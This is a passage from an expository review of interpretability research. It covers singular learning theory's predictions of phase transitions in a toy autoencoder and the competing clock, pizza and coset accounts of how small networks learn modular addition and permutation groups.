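where 0.02055 is the difference in loss. The solution is n ≈ 445. Chen and colleagues predict about 600, because they include a constant as well. Their prior is a bell curve of width 1 around zero for each of the 18 numbers, so it gives less weight to configurations with large weights. The hexagon has longer vectors and larger biases than the pentagon, which adds 6.378 − 3.624 = 2.754 to its relative free energy. The equation becomes

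0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.754

and its solution is n ≈ 601. The change is gradual on this scale. The odds are about 6 to 1 for the pentagon at 500 samples and about 6 to 1 for the hexagon at 700.

A second complication is that their loss omits a factor of ½. Their probability model gives an input a likelihood proportional to exp(−½‖x − x′‖²), so each sample should contribute half its squared error to the free energy. They drop the ½ together with terms that don't depend on the weights, but the ½ multiplies the loss. Keeping it would halve the difference in loss between the two configurations and push the transition to a much larger n.

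| Version of the calculation | Predicted n |
|---|---|
| Squared error, no constant | 445 |
| Squared error, with the prior's constant | 601 |
| Half the squared error, no constant | 1,010 |
| Half the squared error, with the prior's constant | 1,317 |

The prior is one source of constants, and the posterior volume around a minimum is another. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes out this volume for an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, where each fixed direction contributes a factor of √(2π/n), adjusted for curvature. The λ log n term accounts for the n but not the 2π. The hexagon has three more fixed directions than the pentagon, so the 2π factors lower its relative free energy by 1.5 log 2π, or 2.757, which almost exactly cancels the prior's contribution. The curvatures and the extent of the pentagon's flat region also matter, but nobody has included them in the prediction. Chen and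 colleagues acknowledge that the constant terms are "not well-understood".

The two leading terms therefore predict a transition somewhere in the hundreds or low thousands of samples, but not specifically at 600.

### Sampling the posterior

To see whether the transition happens, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which moves randomly through weight space and, given enough time, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. For each value of n they generated ten datasets, and for each dataset they ran six chains from random starting points and kept 3,000 samples. They sorted the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the six vectors and by the number of positive biases.

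The pentagon held most of the posterior at a sample size of n = 500 and the hexagon at n = 700, with the switch between 600 and 700. A pentagon with a positive spare bias was present throughout but never common. Sorting by corners can mislead, since a weight setting with five corners may look nothing like a regular pentagon. Grouping similar posterior samples at several values of n and inspecting the groups showed that they did match the known polygons.

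The same test was also run with fewer features. With four features, no transition occurred, as expected, since a square reconstructs every input perfectly. With five, the posterior moved from the square to the pentagon. The formula also correctly predicted that a square with a positive spare bias would never dominate the posterior, although its loss is lower than that of the plain square.

How much the agreement at 600 proves depends on whether the sampling code included the factor ½. The description of the sampling refers back to the probability model, which includes it. If the code did too, the constants would have to add up to about −3, instead of +2.754, for the transition to fall at 650 samples. The omitted terms might supply the difference, but then the match with 601 would be a coincidence. If the code used the plain squared error, the prediction is about right. Either way, the experiment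 shows that the posterior jumps from one polygon to the other, in the predicted direction and at roughly the predicted scale.

Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into the comparison when the sample size n is below 400. The posterior is more spread out, many posterior samples lie far from any known critical point, and higher-loss variants of the square begin to take up a noticeable share of the posterior. Very large n causes a different problem. At n = 4,000, most chains started in the pentagon with a positive spare bias and rarely left it, and only one of those reached the hexagon.

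### Plateaus in training

The training experiments used ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a fixed set of 1,000 inputs, in batches of 20. One set of runs started from a square with a little random noise added to the weights. Chen and colleagues chose this start to make training pass through high-loss configurations, so the runs don't show how often a randomly initialised network would do so. Only about a quarter of the runs from 30 random seeds made any transition. A second set of 400 runs started from weights sampled from the posterior at n = 100.

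In both sets, the loss levelled off at the values calculated for the known critical points. The longest chain of transitions went through four of these points. In the table below, a silent feature outputs zero for every input, and a constant feature always outputs its average of 1/12.

| Configuration | Stored | Constant | Silent | Loss | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one silent corner | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.153 | 4.1 |
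| Square | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.104 | 5.8 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.069 | 7.7 |
| Pentagon, spare bias positive | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.062 | 9.9 |

The other chains were shorter and included only squares. The number of stored features went from one to two to three in one chain, from two to three to four in another, and from one to two in the last. At every transition the loss fell and the estimated λ rose, a pattern that Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases".

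Apart from the final move in the table, every transition in these chains turned one constant output into a stored feature, and the silent features stayed silent. The network's formula explains why. As long as an output is zero on every training input, a small change in its bias has no effect on the loss, so gradient descent does not change the bias. A constant output is above zero, so it does receive a gradient. The number of features a run ended up storing therefore depended largely on how many were silent at the start.

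The estimates of λ are rough. Chen and colleagues used the same sampler settings throughout training because they couldn't know in advance which plateau a run would reach. With those settings, the sampler slid to a lower plateau at the most degenerate points, which made the estimate negative. They got the non-negative figures in the tables by using smaller steps for the more degenerate points and discarding any sampling run that spent more than 5% of its time below the starting loss. They relied only on the order of the estimates, which isn't perfect either, since the estimate for the pentagon with a positive spare bias is higher than the hexagon's although their exact coefficients are equal.

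In a later experiment, the estimated λ fell along with the loss. *Dead-Direction Signatures*, a 2026 study of substitutes for the LLC that take less compute, includes a run of the same model with six features and two hidden dimensions, but the features had unequal importance and the optimizer was Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. By the main drop in the loss, at about step 250, the estimated LLC had fallen to less than a third of its initial value. However, that initial value was measured at the untrained weights, which are not near a critical point, so it means little. The result therefore doesn't contradict the staircases, which run from plateau to plateau, but it does show that the estimate needn't rise as the loss falls over a whole training run, even in this model.

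### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

The same polygons turn up in the posterior and in training, so Chen and colleagues could check their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart at some sample size. Leaving the constants aside, two configurations have equal free energies when

n / log n = −Δλ / ΔL

where Δλ and ΔL are the changes in λ and in the loss. When the loss falls, a solution exists only if λ rises. If λ fell too, the new configuration would be ahead at every sample size and there would be nothing to cross. Grokking is a hard case for this reason, since there the training loss is nearly equal before and after. A chain of transitions should also get steadily more expensive, in the sense that each one adds more λ per unit of loss removed than the one before, if the Bayesian transitions are to come in the same order as the training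 ones.

The longest chain fits, with λ rising by about 34 per unit decrease in loss at the first transition, by 35 to 56 at the second, depending on the value used for the square, and by 216 at the third. Chen and colleagues couldn't tell whether two transitions in the other chains have Bayesian counterparts. Both start from a square with only one stored feature, and the estimated λ rises by 0.2 in one and by less than 0.1 in the other, with standard deviations around 0.9.

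This evidence is weaker than it looks, judging by their own numbers. They place the Bayesian counterpart of the step from square to pentagon at about 380 samples, and the same calculation puts the counterparts of all the earlier steps lower still. They warn against relying on the formula in that range. Only the last step, in which the pentagon's spare bias turns positive, has a predicted crossing well above 400, at about 1,600 samples. By then the hexagon should outweigh either pentagon by more than a hundred million to one, so the predicted transition only reorders two configurations that hold almost none of the posterior. Their definition allows such a transition, which makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy.

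If training followed the posterior, we also wouldn't expect the last step with a training set of only 1,000 inputs. At that size the formula, with the paper's constants, gives odds of about 30 to 1 for the plain pentagon over the one with a positive spare bias, yet training moved to the latter. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is only that a crossing exists at some n. But gradient descent lowers the loss on the data it has, and these runs give no evidence that it avoids solutions whose λ is too high for the number of samples.

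It's also unclear how surprising it should be that λ rises in steps as the loss falls in steps. In this model, the main way to reduce the loss is to store another feature, which fixes more of the weights, so almost any procedure that reduces the loss step by step would produce a rising λ. A stronger test would need two configurations where the one that stores more features doesn't fix more of the weights, or a transition that gradient descent could easily make but the hypothesis rules out.

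The transition with the best Bayesian evidence, from pentagon to hexagon, never appeared in training. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may happen with a low probability at each step. The free parameters suggest a more specific explanation. Inside the pentagon's flat region, the sixth feature's vector and bias don't affect any output, so no training input gives them a gradient. These three free parameters increase the pentagon's share of the posterior, but they also leave gradient descent with no slope to follow towards the hexagon. The alternative route, through the pentagon with a positive spare bias, leads to a local minimum where every change except a rotation raises the loss, so a run that gets there has to raise its loss before it can reach the hexagon.

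### Bayesian inference and gradient descent

The failure to reach the hexagon illustrates a general objection to SLT, which is that it describes ideal Bayesian inference and not gradient descent. The reader of *Towards Developmental Interpretability* who called the link between the two a missing piece noted that ideal Bayesian inference is computationally intractable. They suggested extending SLT to a procedure that someone could run, such as gradient descent or a Markov chain, and speculated that some geometric quantity might govern how long the chain takes to converge, much as λ governs how much data is needed.

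The agenda's founders had already argued that transitions in the posterior and transitions in training have a common cause in the geometry of the loss. Chen and colleagues explain how this applies to the polygons. They argue that the posterior and gradient descent lead to the same configurations because the posterior concentrates around critical points, which also shape the paths of gradient descent.

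This seems to be the right explanation of why the configurations match, but it explains the transitions less well, because the two processes depend on different aspects of the geometry. A region's posterior weight depends on its loss and volume, wherever the region is, while gradient descent depends on the slope at its current position. The flat region around the pentagon has a large volume and no slope, which increases its posterior weight but also stops training. Sampling can get stuck there too, since the chains at n = 4,000 were meant to follow the posterior but stayed in the same kind of pentagon as the longest training run.

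Work on other models has run into the same difficulty. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a Bayesian theory of how one kind of circuit forms, notes that noiseless training can get stuck in a local minimum, whereas idealised Bayesian sampling eventually escapes if there is some noise. Its theory agreed with training partly because the researchers had filtered out the runs that got stuck. Elhage and colleagues similarly trained each network several times and kept the best. This filtering makes sense for finding the configuration with the lowest loss, but it removes the runs in which training differs from the posterior.

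Others have tried to connect the two processes directly. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) models the long-run behaviour of stochastic gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material whose structure depends on the learning coefficient, and reports experiments that support the model. It leaves adaptive optimisers such as Adam for future work. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests whether free energy predicts the rate of transitions in the autoencoder.

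The opposing staircases have also appeared outside this model. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, and trained an agent to find a piece of cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes, and otherwise it could be anywhere. The agent first learned to move up and left at random, then to head for the top-left region, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each change of strategy, its shortfall in reward dropped and its estimated LLC rose. Murfet co-wrote both this paper and the autoencoder study, so it isn't an independent replication. Elliott and colleagues describe the relation between the Bayesian theory and stages of ordinary training as conjectural, and Levine calls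 it "a central open question" whether SLT's geometry predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

### What SLT added to the polygons

Elhage and colleagues could compare the losses of different arrangements, but for these data that comparison picks out the hexagon and explains a pentagon only as a failure of training. SLT explains why a Bayesian learner with 500 samples would favour the pentagon even though its loss is higher. Elhage and colleagues also saw "energy level" jumps in a single run. The catalogue of critical points lists the plateaus between such jumps with their calculated heights, and the training runs matched this list. The heights follow from the formula for the loss and the polygons' geometry, so this part of the work didn't need the LLC.

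SLT explains the order of the plateaus only in part. It correctly predicts that λ rises as training proceeds, but not which of the many permitted transitions a run will make or when. The distinction between silent and constant outputs, which comes from looking at what each part of the network computes, explains more about this.

The Bayesian analysis relied on the earlier polygon account. To find how much of the posterior each configuration holds, Chen and colleagues had to divide the space of weights into regions, which they did by counting corners and positive biases. They could do this because they already knew which features the network had to represent and what arrangements to look for. When the arrangements are unknown, a researcher can still estimate λ during training and look for jumps, but has to work out what the network has learned before saying which configurations the posterior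 is moving between.

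## The algorithm found inside modular-addition networks

Nobody chooses the features of a modular-addition network in advance, so researchers had to examine its trained weights to work out what it had learned. The question arose from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to fill in the missing entries of operation tables. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't indicate that 5 comes after 4.

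Their most dramatic example was division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training. The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little generalisation before 100,000 and needed almost a million to do as well on the other half. Networks took longer to generalise when trained on less data. On a table of products of permutations, with 25–30% of the entries used for training, reducing that share by one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training, although the division run did not use it.

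Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of some trained networks. For modular addition the numbers lay around a circle, and for permutations they formed clusters that matched known subsets of the group. These patterns suggested that the networks had found some of the structure of the tables, but didn't show how the networks used it to compute an answer.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) answered that question in detail for one network. They took p = 113, which gives 12,769 sums, and trained on a random 30% of them. Their one-layer transformer turns each number into an embedding, a learned list of 128 values. Four attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, combine the two embeddings and pass the result to 512 ReLU neurons. A final set of weights turns the neurons' activations into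 113 logits, one score for each possible answer. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each a single step on the whole training set, using the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. The network fitted its training sums quickly and generalised after about 10,000 epochs.

### Addition as rotation

The algorithm represents numbers as angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p, and place the number a at the angle wa on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn leaves an angle unchanged, just as adding p leaves a number unchanged modulo p. The computation has four steps.

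1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The network can store cos(wc) and sin(wc) as fixed weights, so this step needs no further multiplication of one activation by another.
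4. The output weights add up the results for all the frequencies in use. The total is largest at c = a + b modulo p, where every cosine equals 1.

In the example 5 + 4 modulo 7, with frequency 1, each unit adds 51.4 degrees to the angle. The cosine and sine are (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4. The cosine of the summed angle is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and its sine is (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. These are the coordinates of 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2, which is the correct answer. The table gives every candidate's score for this frequency and the other two.

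| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but its score is only 0.38 above the next-best answer's. Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so when the frequencies are added, the wrong answers' scores tend to cancel while the right answer's scores add up. Frequencies 1 and 2 together give a lead of 1.60, and all three give 3.50.

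With p = 113 the problem is much worse, because neighbouring points on the circle are only about 3 degrees apart. On any single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.9985, a lead of 0.0015. The trained network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight these equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59, a lead of 2.41. The network's final loss corresponds to a lead of about 15. To reach that, the network would have to multiply the scores by about 9,700 with one frequency, but only by about 6 with these five. Large multipliers require large weights, which weight decay penalises.

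A network doesn't need many frequencies. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that if the frequencies are random, the number needed for a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their bound gives at least a 50% chance that four random frequencies produce a lead of more than 0.4. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically.

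### The evidence in one trained network

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embedding, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable magnitude, and the later layers made significant use of five. They call these five the key frequencies. The weights from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of their overall size.

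If the network uses the proposed algorithm, the neurons' activations along each of these directions should vary as cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). These functions explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

Most individual neurons also worked with one frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single key frequency explained over 85% of the variance. The 44 neurons for frequency 14 affected the logits almost entirely through waves of that frequency, and the same was true of the other groups. The network therefore runs five nearly separate copies of the calculation and adds up the results.

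The interventions tested both whether these parts were necessary and whether they were enough. Uniform guessing would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
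| Replace the logits with the fitted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activations | 5.27 |

Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The improvements in the table are large in relative terms, but the loss was already negligible. It matters more that the network still worked with nearly everything outside the proposed circuit deleted.

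This is strong evidence about what the network represents and how it reads off the answer, but weaker evidence about how attention and ReLU neurons perform the multiplications in step 2. Most of the later disagreement concerns that step.

### A gradual mechanism behind a sudden score

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, they could look for it in versions of the network from earlier in training. They defined two measures, which both start by writing the logits as a sum of waves in a and b.

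Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything except the constant term and the waves for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the five key frequencies. It is low if the circuit can solve the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums after deleting only the key frequencies. A memorised answer should be spread over many frequencies, so deleting five of them should hardly matter. If excluded loss rises, the network has come to rely on the circuit even for sums it had already memorised.

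| Stage | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | stays low | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the network gradually shifts from memorised answers to the Fourier algorithm, but the ordinary loss curves show almost no sign of this. The loss on unseen sums does not drop sharply until the cleanup stage, thousands of epochs after the algorithm began to form, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorising solution.

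Steady growth in the circuit can produce a sudden jump in accuracy. Suppose that on every unseen sum, the remains of memorisation give some wrong answer an advantage of 5, while the circuit's advantage for the right answer grows from zero by 1 every 1,000 epochs. Accuracy is zero until epoch 5,000 and perfect afterwards, even though the circuit grows at the same rate throughout. In a real network the advantages differ from sum to sum, so accuracy rises steeply rather than instantly.

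In the cleanup stage, however, the sum of the squared weights fell sharply, and the weights quickly became concentrated on fewer frequencies. A theory that links grokking to an abrupt change in the weights could therefore be describing the removal of the memorising solution, even if the circuit formed gradually.

Later measurements support the order of events. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tracked both measures in transformers trained from 29 random seeds. On average, restricted loss was halfway through its fall 1,966 steps before the network generalised, and excluded loss was halfway through its rise 1,026 steps before, with a spread of about 650 steps for each. The effective number of dimensions in the neurons' input and output weights also shrank 860 to 960 steps before generalisation, while that of the embedding shrank at about the same time as generalisation.

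Parts of the algorithm may be present even earlier. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) looked at simpler ReLU networks, including some that could not generalise because many of their training labels were wrong. Networks that scored 0.40% still contained usable phases, which are the offsets of the waves in their weights. Idealised networks built from those phases scored 95.8%. The same method also gave substantial accuracy when applied to networks that had fitted their training data but not yet generalised. The study concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm "that was already there". That conclusion seems a little strong, because the researchers supplied the clean waves themselves, and a network with the right phases may still be unable to use them.

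*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) reports that in every run, the network fit all the training sums, then got a few wrong again for a while. The loss later stayed nearly flat while the features changed.

Restricted and excluded loss can track the circuit's growth only in hindsight, because computing them requires the key frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when the transition would happen, and that their measures applied only to small networks on this task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) objects that the three stages describe training at a high level without explaining the optimisation that produces them.

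### Clock or pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the algorithm described above the "clock" and argued that similar networks often use a different one. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which gives each input a fixed weight. The clock requires multiplying one input by a quantity that depends on the other. Ordinary attention can do this, but constant attention can only add the two embeddings.

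The algorithm they called the pizza starts with this addition. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the two numbers lie at 257 and 206 degrees on the circle, and their midpoint lies inside it at 231 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 463 degrees, or 103 after a full turn, which is again the angle for 2. To double an angle t, the neurons can use the approximation cos(2t) ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|. Two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

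The method works less well when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. The midpoint of 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the centre, but that of 1 and 4 is only 0.22, which leaves a weak signal. The two algorithms therefore predict different logits for each frequency:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

Zhong and colleagues measured this distinction with distance irrelevance, which compares how much the correct answer's logit varies among inputs with the same a − b to how much it varies across all inputs. A low value means that the logit depends strongly on a − b, as in the pizza. A second measurement, gradient symmetricity, tests whether the same small change to the embedding of a or b has the same effect on a logit. The effects should match in the pizza, where only the sum of the embeddings matters, but generally not in the clock.

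| Network | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 0.17 | 99.37% |
| Ordinary attention | 0.85 | 33.36% |

They also isolated single circles in the embedding of the network with constant attention. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the resulting logits, and the clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, so combining copies of the algorithm compensates for the weaknesses of each.

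When they increased the strength of attention between these two extremes, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. The researchers call this an algorithmic phase transition. It occurs across networks trained with different settings, so it is neither a Bayesian phase transition nor a dynamical one. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms.

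Many others fitted neither description well. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. Some embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### The case for one shared structure

In 2025, a group based mainly at McGill University and the research institute Mila challenged the division into clocks and pizzas. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, looked at all the neurons that share a frequency together, before the ReLU. Each of these neurons receives approximately

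cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are the neuron's phases for the two inputs. They proved that the relation between the phases determines the shape formed by all the inputs. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the inputs fill a flat disc, the same shape that the pizza gets by adding two points on a circle. If φ and ψ are independent, they form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that needs four dimensions. The clock's circle cannot occur at this stage under either condition.

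They then measured the phases in hundreds of trained networks. Networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention had almost identical phase distributions, with φ and ψ nearly equal. The statistical distance between these two distributions was about 0.02, while simpler networks that add the embeddings were about 0.1 from either. In both the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance, and both had the disc. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side produced the torus.

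This is good evidence that the networks called clocks don't have a clock's circle where the neurons receive their input. The two published networks still differ greatly in distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity, which describe the whole network from embedding to logits. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared phases only in networks with one hidden layer. In networks with up to three, they also counted the holes in the shape at each layer and in the logits, and the two kinds of attention gave nearly identical results. But a count of holes ignores sizes and distances, so two networks can have the same count and still differ in how strongly their logits depend on a − b. Whether two such networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail we count as part of an algorithm.

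Part of the conflict with the original circuit may also arise because Nanda and colleagues fitted neuron activations after the ReLU, whereas the later group fitted the inputs before it. The first fit needed products of sines and cosines, and the second mostly needed only sums. Both can be right, because a nonlinear function of a sum contains products. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this fact to explain how a network without attention does the whole task. They trained a network of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron learned one frequency w, added the two cosines with the same phase φ, and affected answer c with a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), so its output phase was twice its input phase.

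Their theory mostly replaces ReLU with squaring, which makes the calculation easy to follow:

(cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ))² = 2cos²(w(a−b)/2) · (1 + cos(w(a+b)+2φ))

Multiplying this by cos(wc + 2φ) gives the neuron's contribution to answer c. It is noisy, but if the phases of the neurons are evenly spread, the terms that depend on φ cancel in the average. What remains is

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b−c))

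which has the clock's cosine and the square of the pizza's extra factor. He and colleagues found phases that were nearly evenly spread, and they describe the cancellation as majority voting among the neurons.

If every frequency contributes equally, the network scores the right answer highest but also scores two wrong answers, 2a and 2b, above the rest. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, scores 1.25. The answers 3 and 1, which equal 5 + 5 and 4 + 4 modulo 7, score 0.375, and all others score −0.5. He et al. therefore call the result a "flawed indicator function". This account describes what individual neurons do more specifically than the clock and pizza accounts, but it applies to a network without attention.

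The remaining dispute about the 2023 transformer is over how much multiplication its attention heads perform. Nanda and colleagues reported that two of the four heads approximately computed products of sines and cosines before the neurons received any input. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied only networks trained modulo 59, with 90% of the table for training and much weaker weight decay. Their results make the clock less plausible as a general account but don't settle what happened in the 2023 transformer. In October 2026, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* still treated that transformer as a well-understood case of the clock.

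### A broader description from number theory

McCracken and colleagues had proposed a more abstract way to unite the accounts, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. If two numbers have no common factor greater than 1, the remainders from dividing an integer by each of them determine its remainder on division by their product. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers called a coset, and the answer is the only number in both sets.

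A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use. The proposal is that a neuron instead responds to an approximate coset, a set of numbers that are close together on the circle for its frequency. In the example modulo 7, a wave of frequency 1 centred on the answer 2 is positive for 1, 2 and 3. A wave of frequency 2 centred on 2 is positive for 5, 2 and 6. Only 2 is in both sets. Adding waves of several frequencies works like intersecting these sets, except that it gives the other answers lower totals rather than ruling them out completely.

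The researchers tested this by replacing neurons with fitted waves. In networks made only of ReLU layers, separate waves in a and b were enough to keep accuracy at 100%, whatever the depth. The later layers of transformers also required waves in a + b. When the modulus was 66, a composite number, networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, as the analogy with the theorem suggests.

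Because the shared algorithm is so general, it leaves out much of what the earlier groups disagreed about. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they treat clocks and pizzas as two implementations of the shared algorithm. They couldn't explain why one-layer networks without trainable embeddings learn every frequency, up to half the modulus, while adding trainable embeddings or another layer reduces the number to a handful.

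### Representations or cosets

The integers modulo p form a group under addition, meaning a set with an operation that combines any two elements and can be undone. If the Fourier algorithm is a special case of something networks learn for every group, networks trained on other groups should learn counterparts of it.

Finding a counterpart to the addition algorithm in networks trained on multiplication may require the right choice of waves. Power and colleagues noted that multiplying nonzero numbers modulo p is the same as addition modulo p − 1 under different labels. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so we can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. An earlier study found no sparse set of frequencies in networks trained on multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead analyses such a network with waves that follow the relabelled order. A Fourier transform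 that ignores this order can make a structured network look unstructured.

Permutations are a harder test because the order in which we combine them matters. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studied networks that learned to combine the 120 permutations of five objects. It proposed that the network turns each permutation into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with each candidate answer. This mapping to matrices is called a representation. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the procedure becomes the Fourier algorithm.

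In the main network Chughtai and colleagues studied, patterns from just two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Using only those patterns reduced the test loss by 70%, and removing them destroyed the network's performance. Across random seeds, the networks used the same general method but learned different representations in different orders. The team took this as evidence that networks share general principles without converging on identical circuits.

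Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case in which the matrices are single numbers. They proposed that the network works by elimination. Suppose it has to find the effect of applying permutation y and then permutation x. One neuron might be used to rule out the possibility that the combination moves object 5 to place 1. Its weights assign a number to each of the five places. The neuron's input from y is the number assigned to the place where y moves object 5, and its input from x is the number assigned to the place whose contents x moves to place 1. If these are the same place, the numbers cancel and the neuron doesn't fire. If the neuron fires, the combination can't move object 5 to place 1, and the output weights lower the score of every answer that does.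 Twenty-five possibilities of this kind are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

The permutations that move 5 to 1 form a coset. Measurements of how little a neuron's input varies within each coset supported this account. In 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on permutations of six, over 99% of the neurons concentrated on cosets to some degree, nearly always extremely strongly. Removing the neurons that didn't concentrate left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

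Interventions also had the predicted effects. Reversing the sign of the input from one permutation reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100% because the two inputs still cancelled. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value, which lets a neuron respond to mismatches in both directions, lowered the loss further. Stander and colleagues argued that there would be no reason to expect this if the network were using matrix multiplication.

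Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that each side had noticed a real property of the neurons but neither had a complete explanation. They tested each explanation by turning it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The program must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves open, so gaps lower the guaranteed accuracy. They applied this test to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects.

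| Basis for the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets alone | 0% | not reported |
| Combined explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

In the combined explanation, the matrices from representation theory shuffle a small set of vectors, and a complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set. This explains why networks learn one representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The more common representation needs 5² = 25 neurons, and the rarer one needs 10² = 100.

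The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest, many of which turned out to deviate from the proposed circuit. Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier interventions on a network known not to fit the coset explanation, and the results went in the same direction as before. Interventions can therefore rule out an explanation, but passing them is weaker support than it appears. A guarantee of 0% is not conclusive evidence against an explanation either, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may lower the guarantee unnecessarily.

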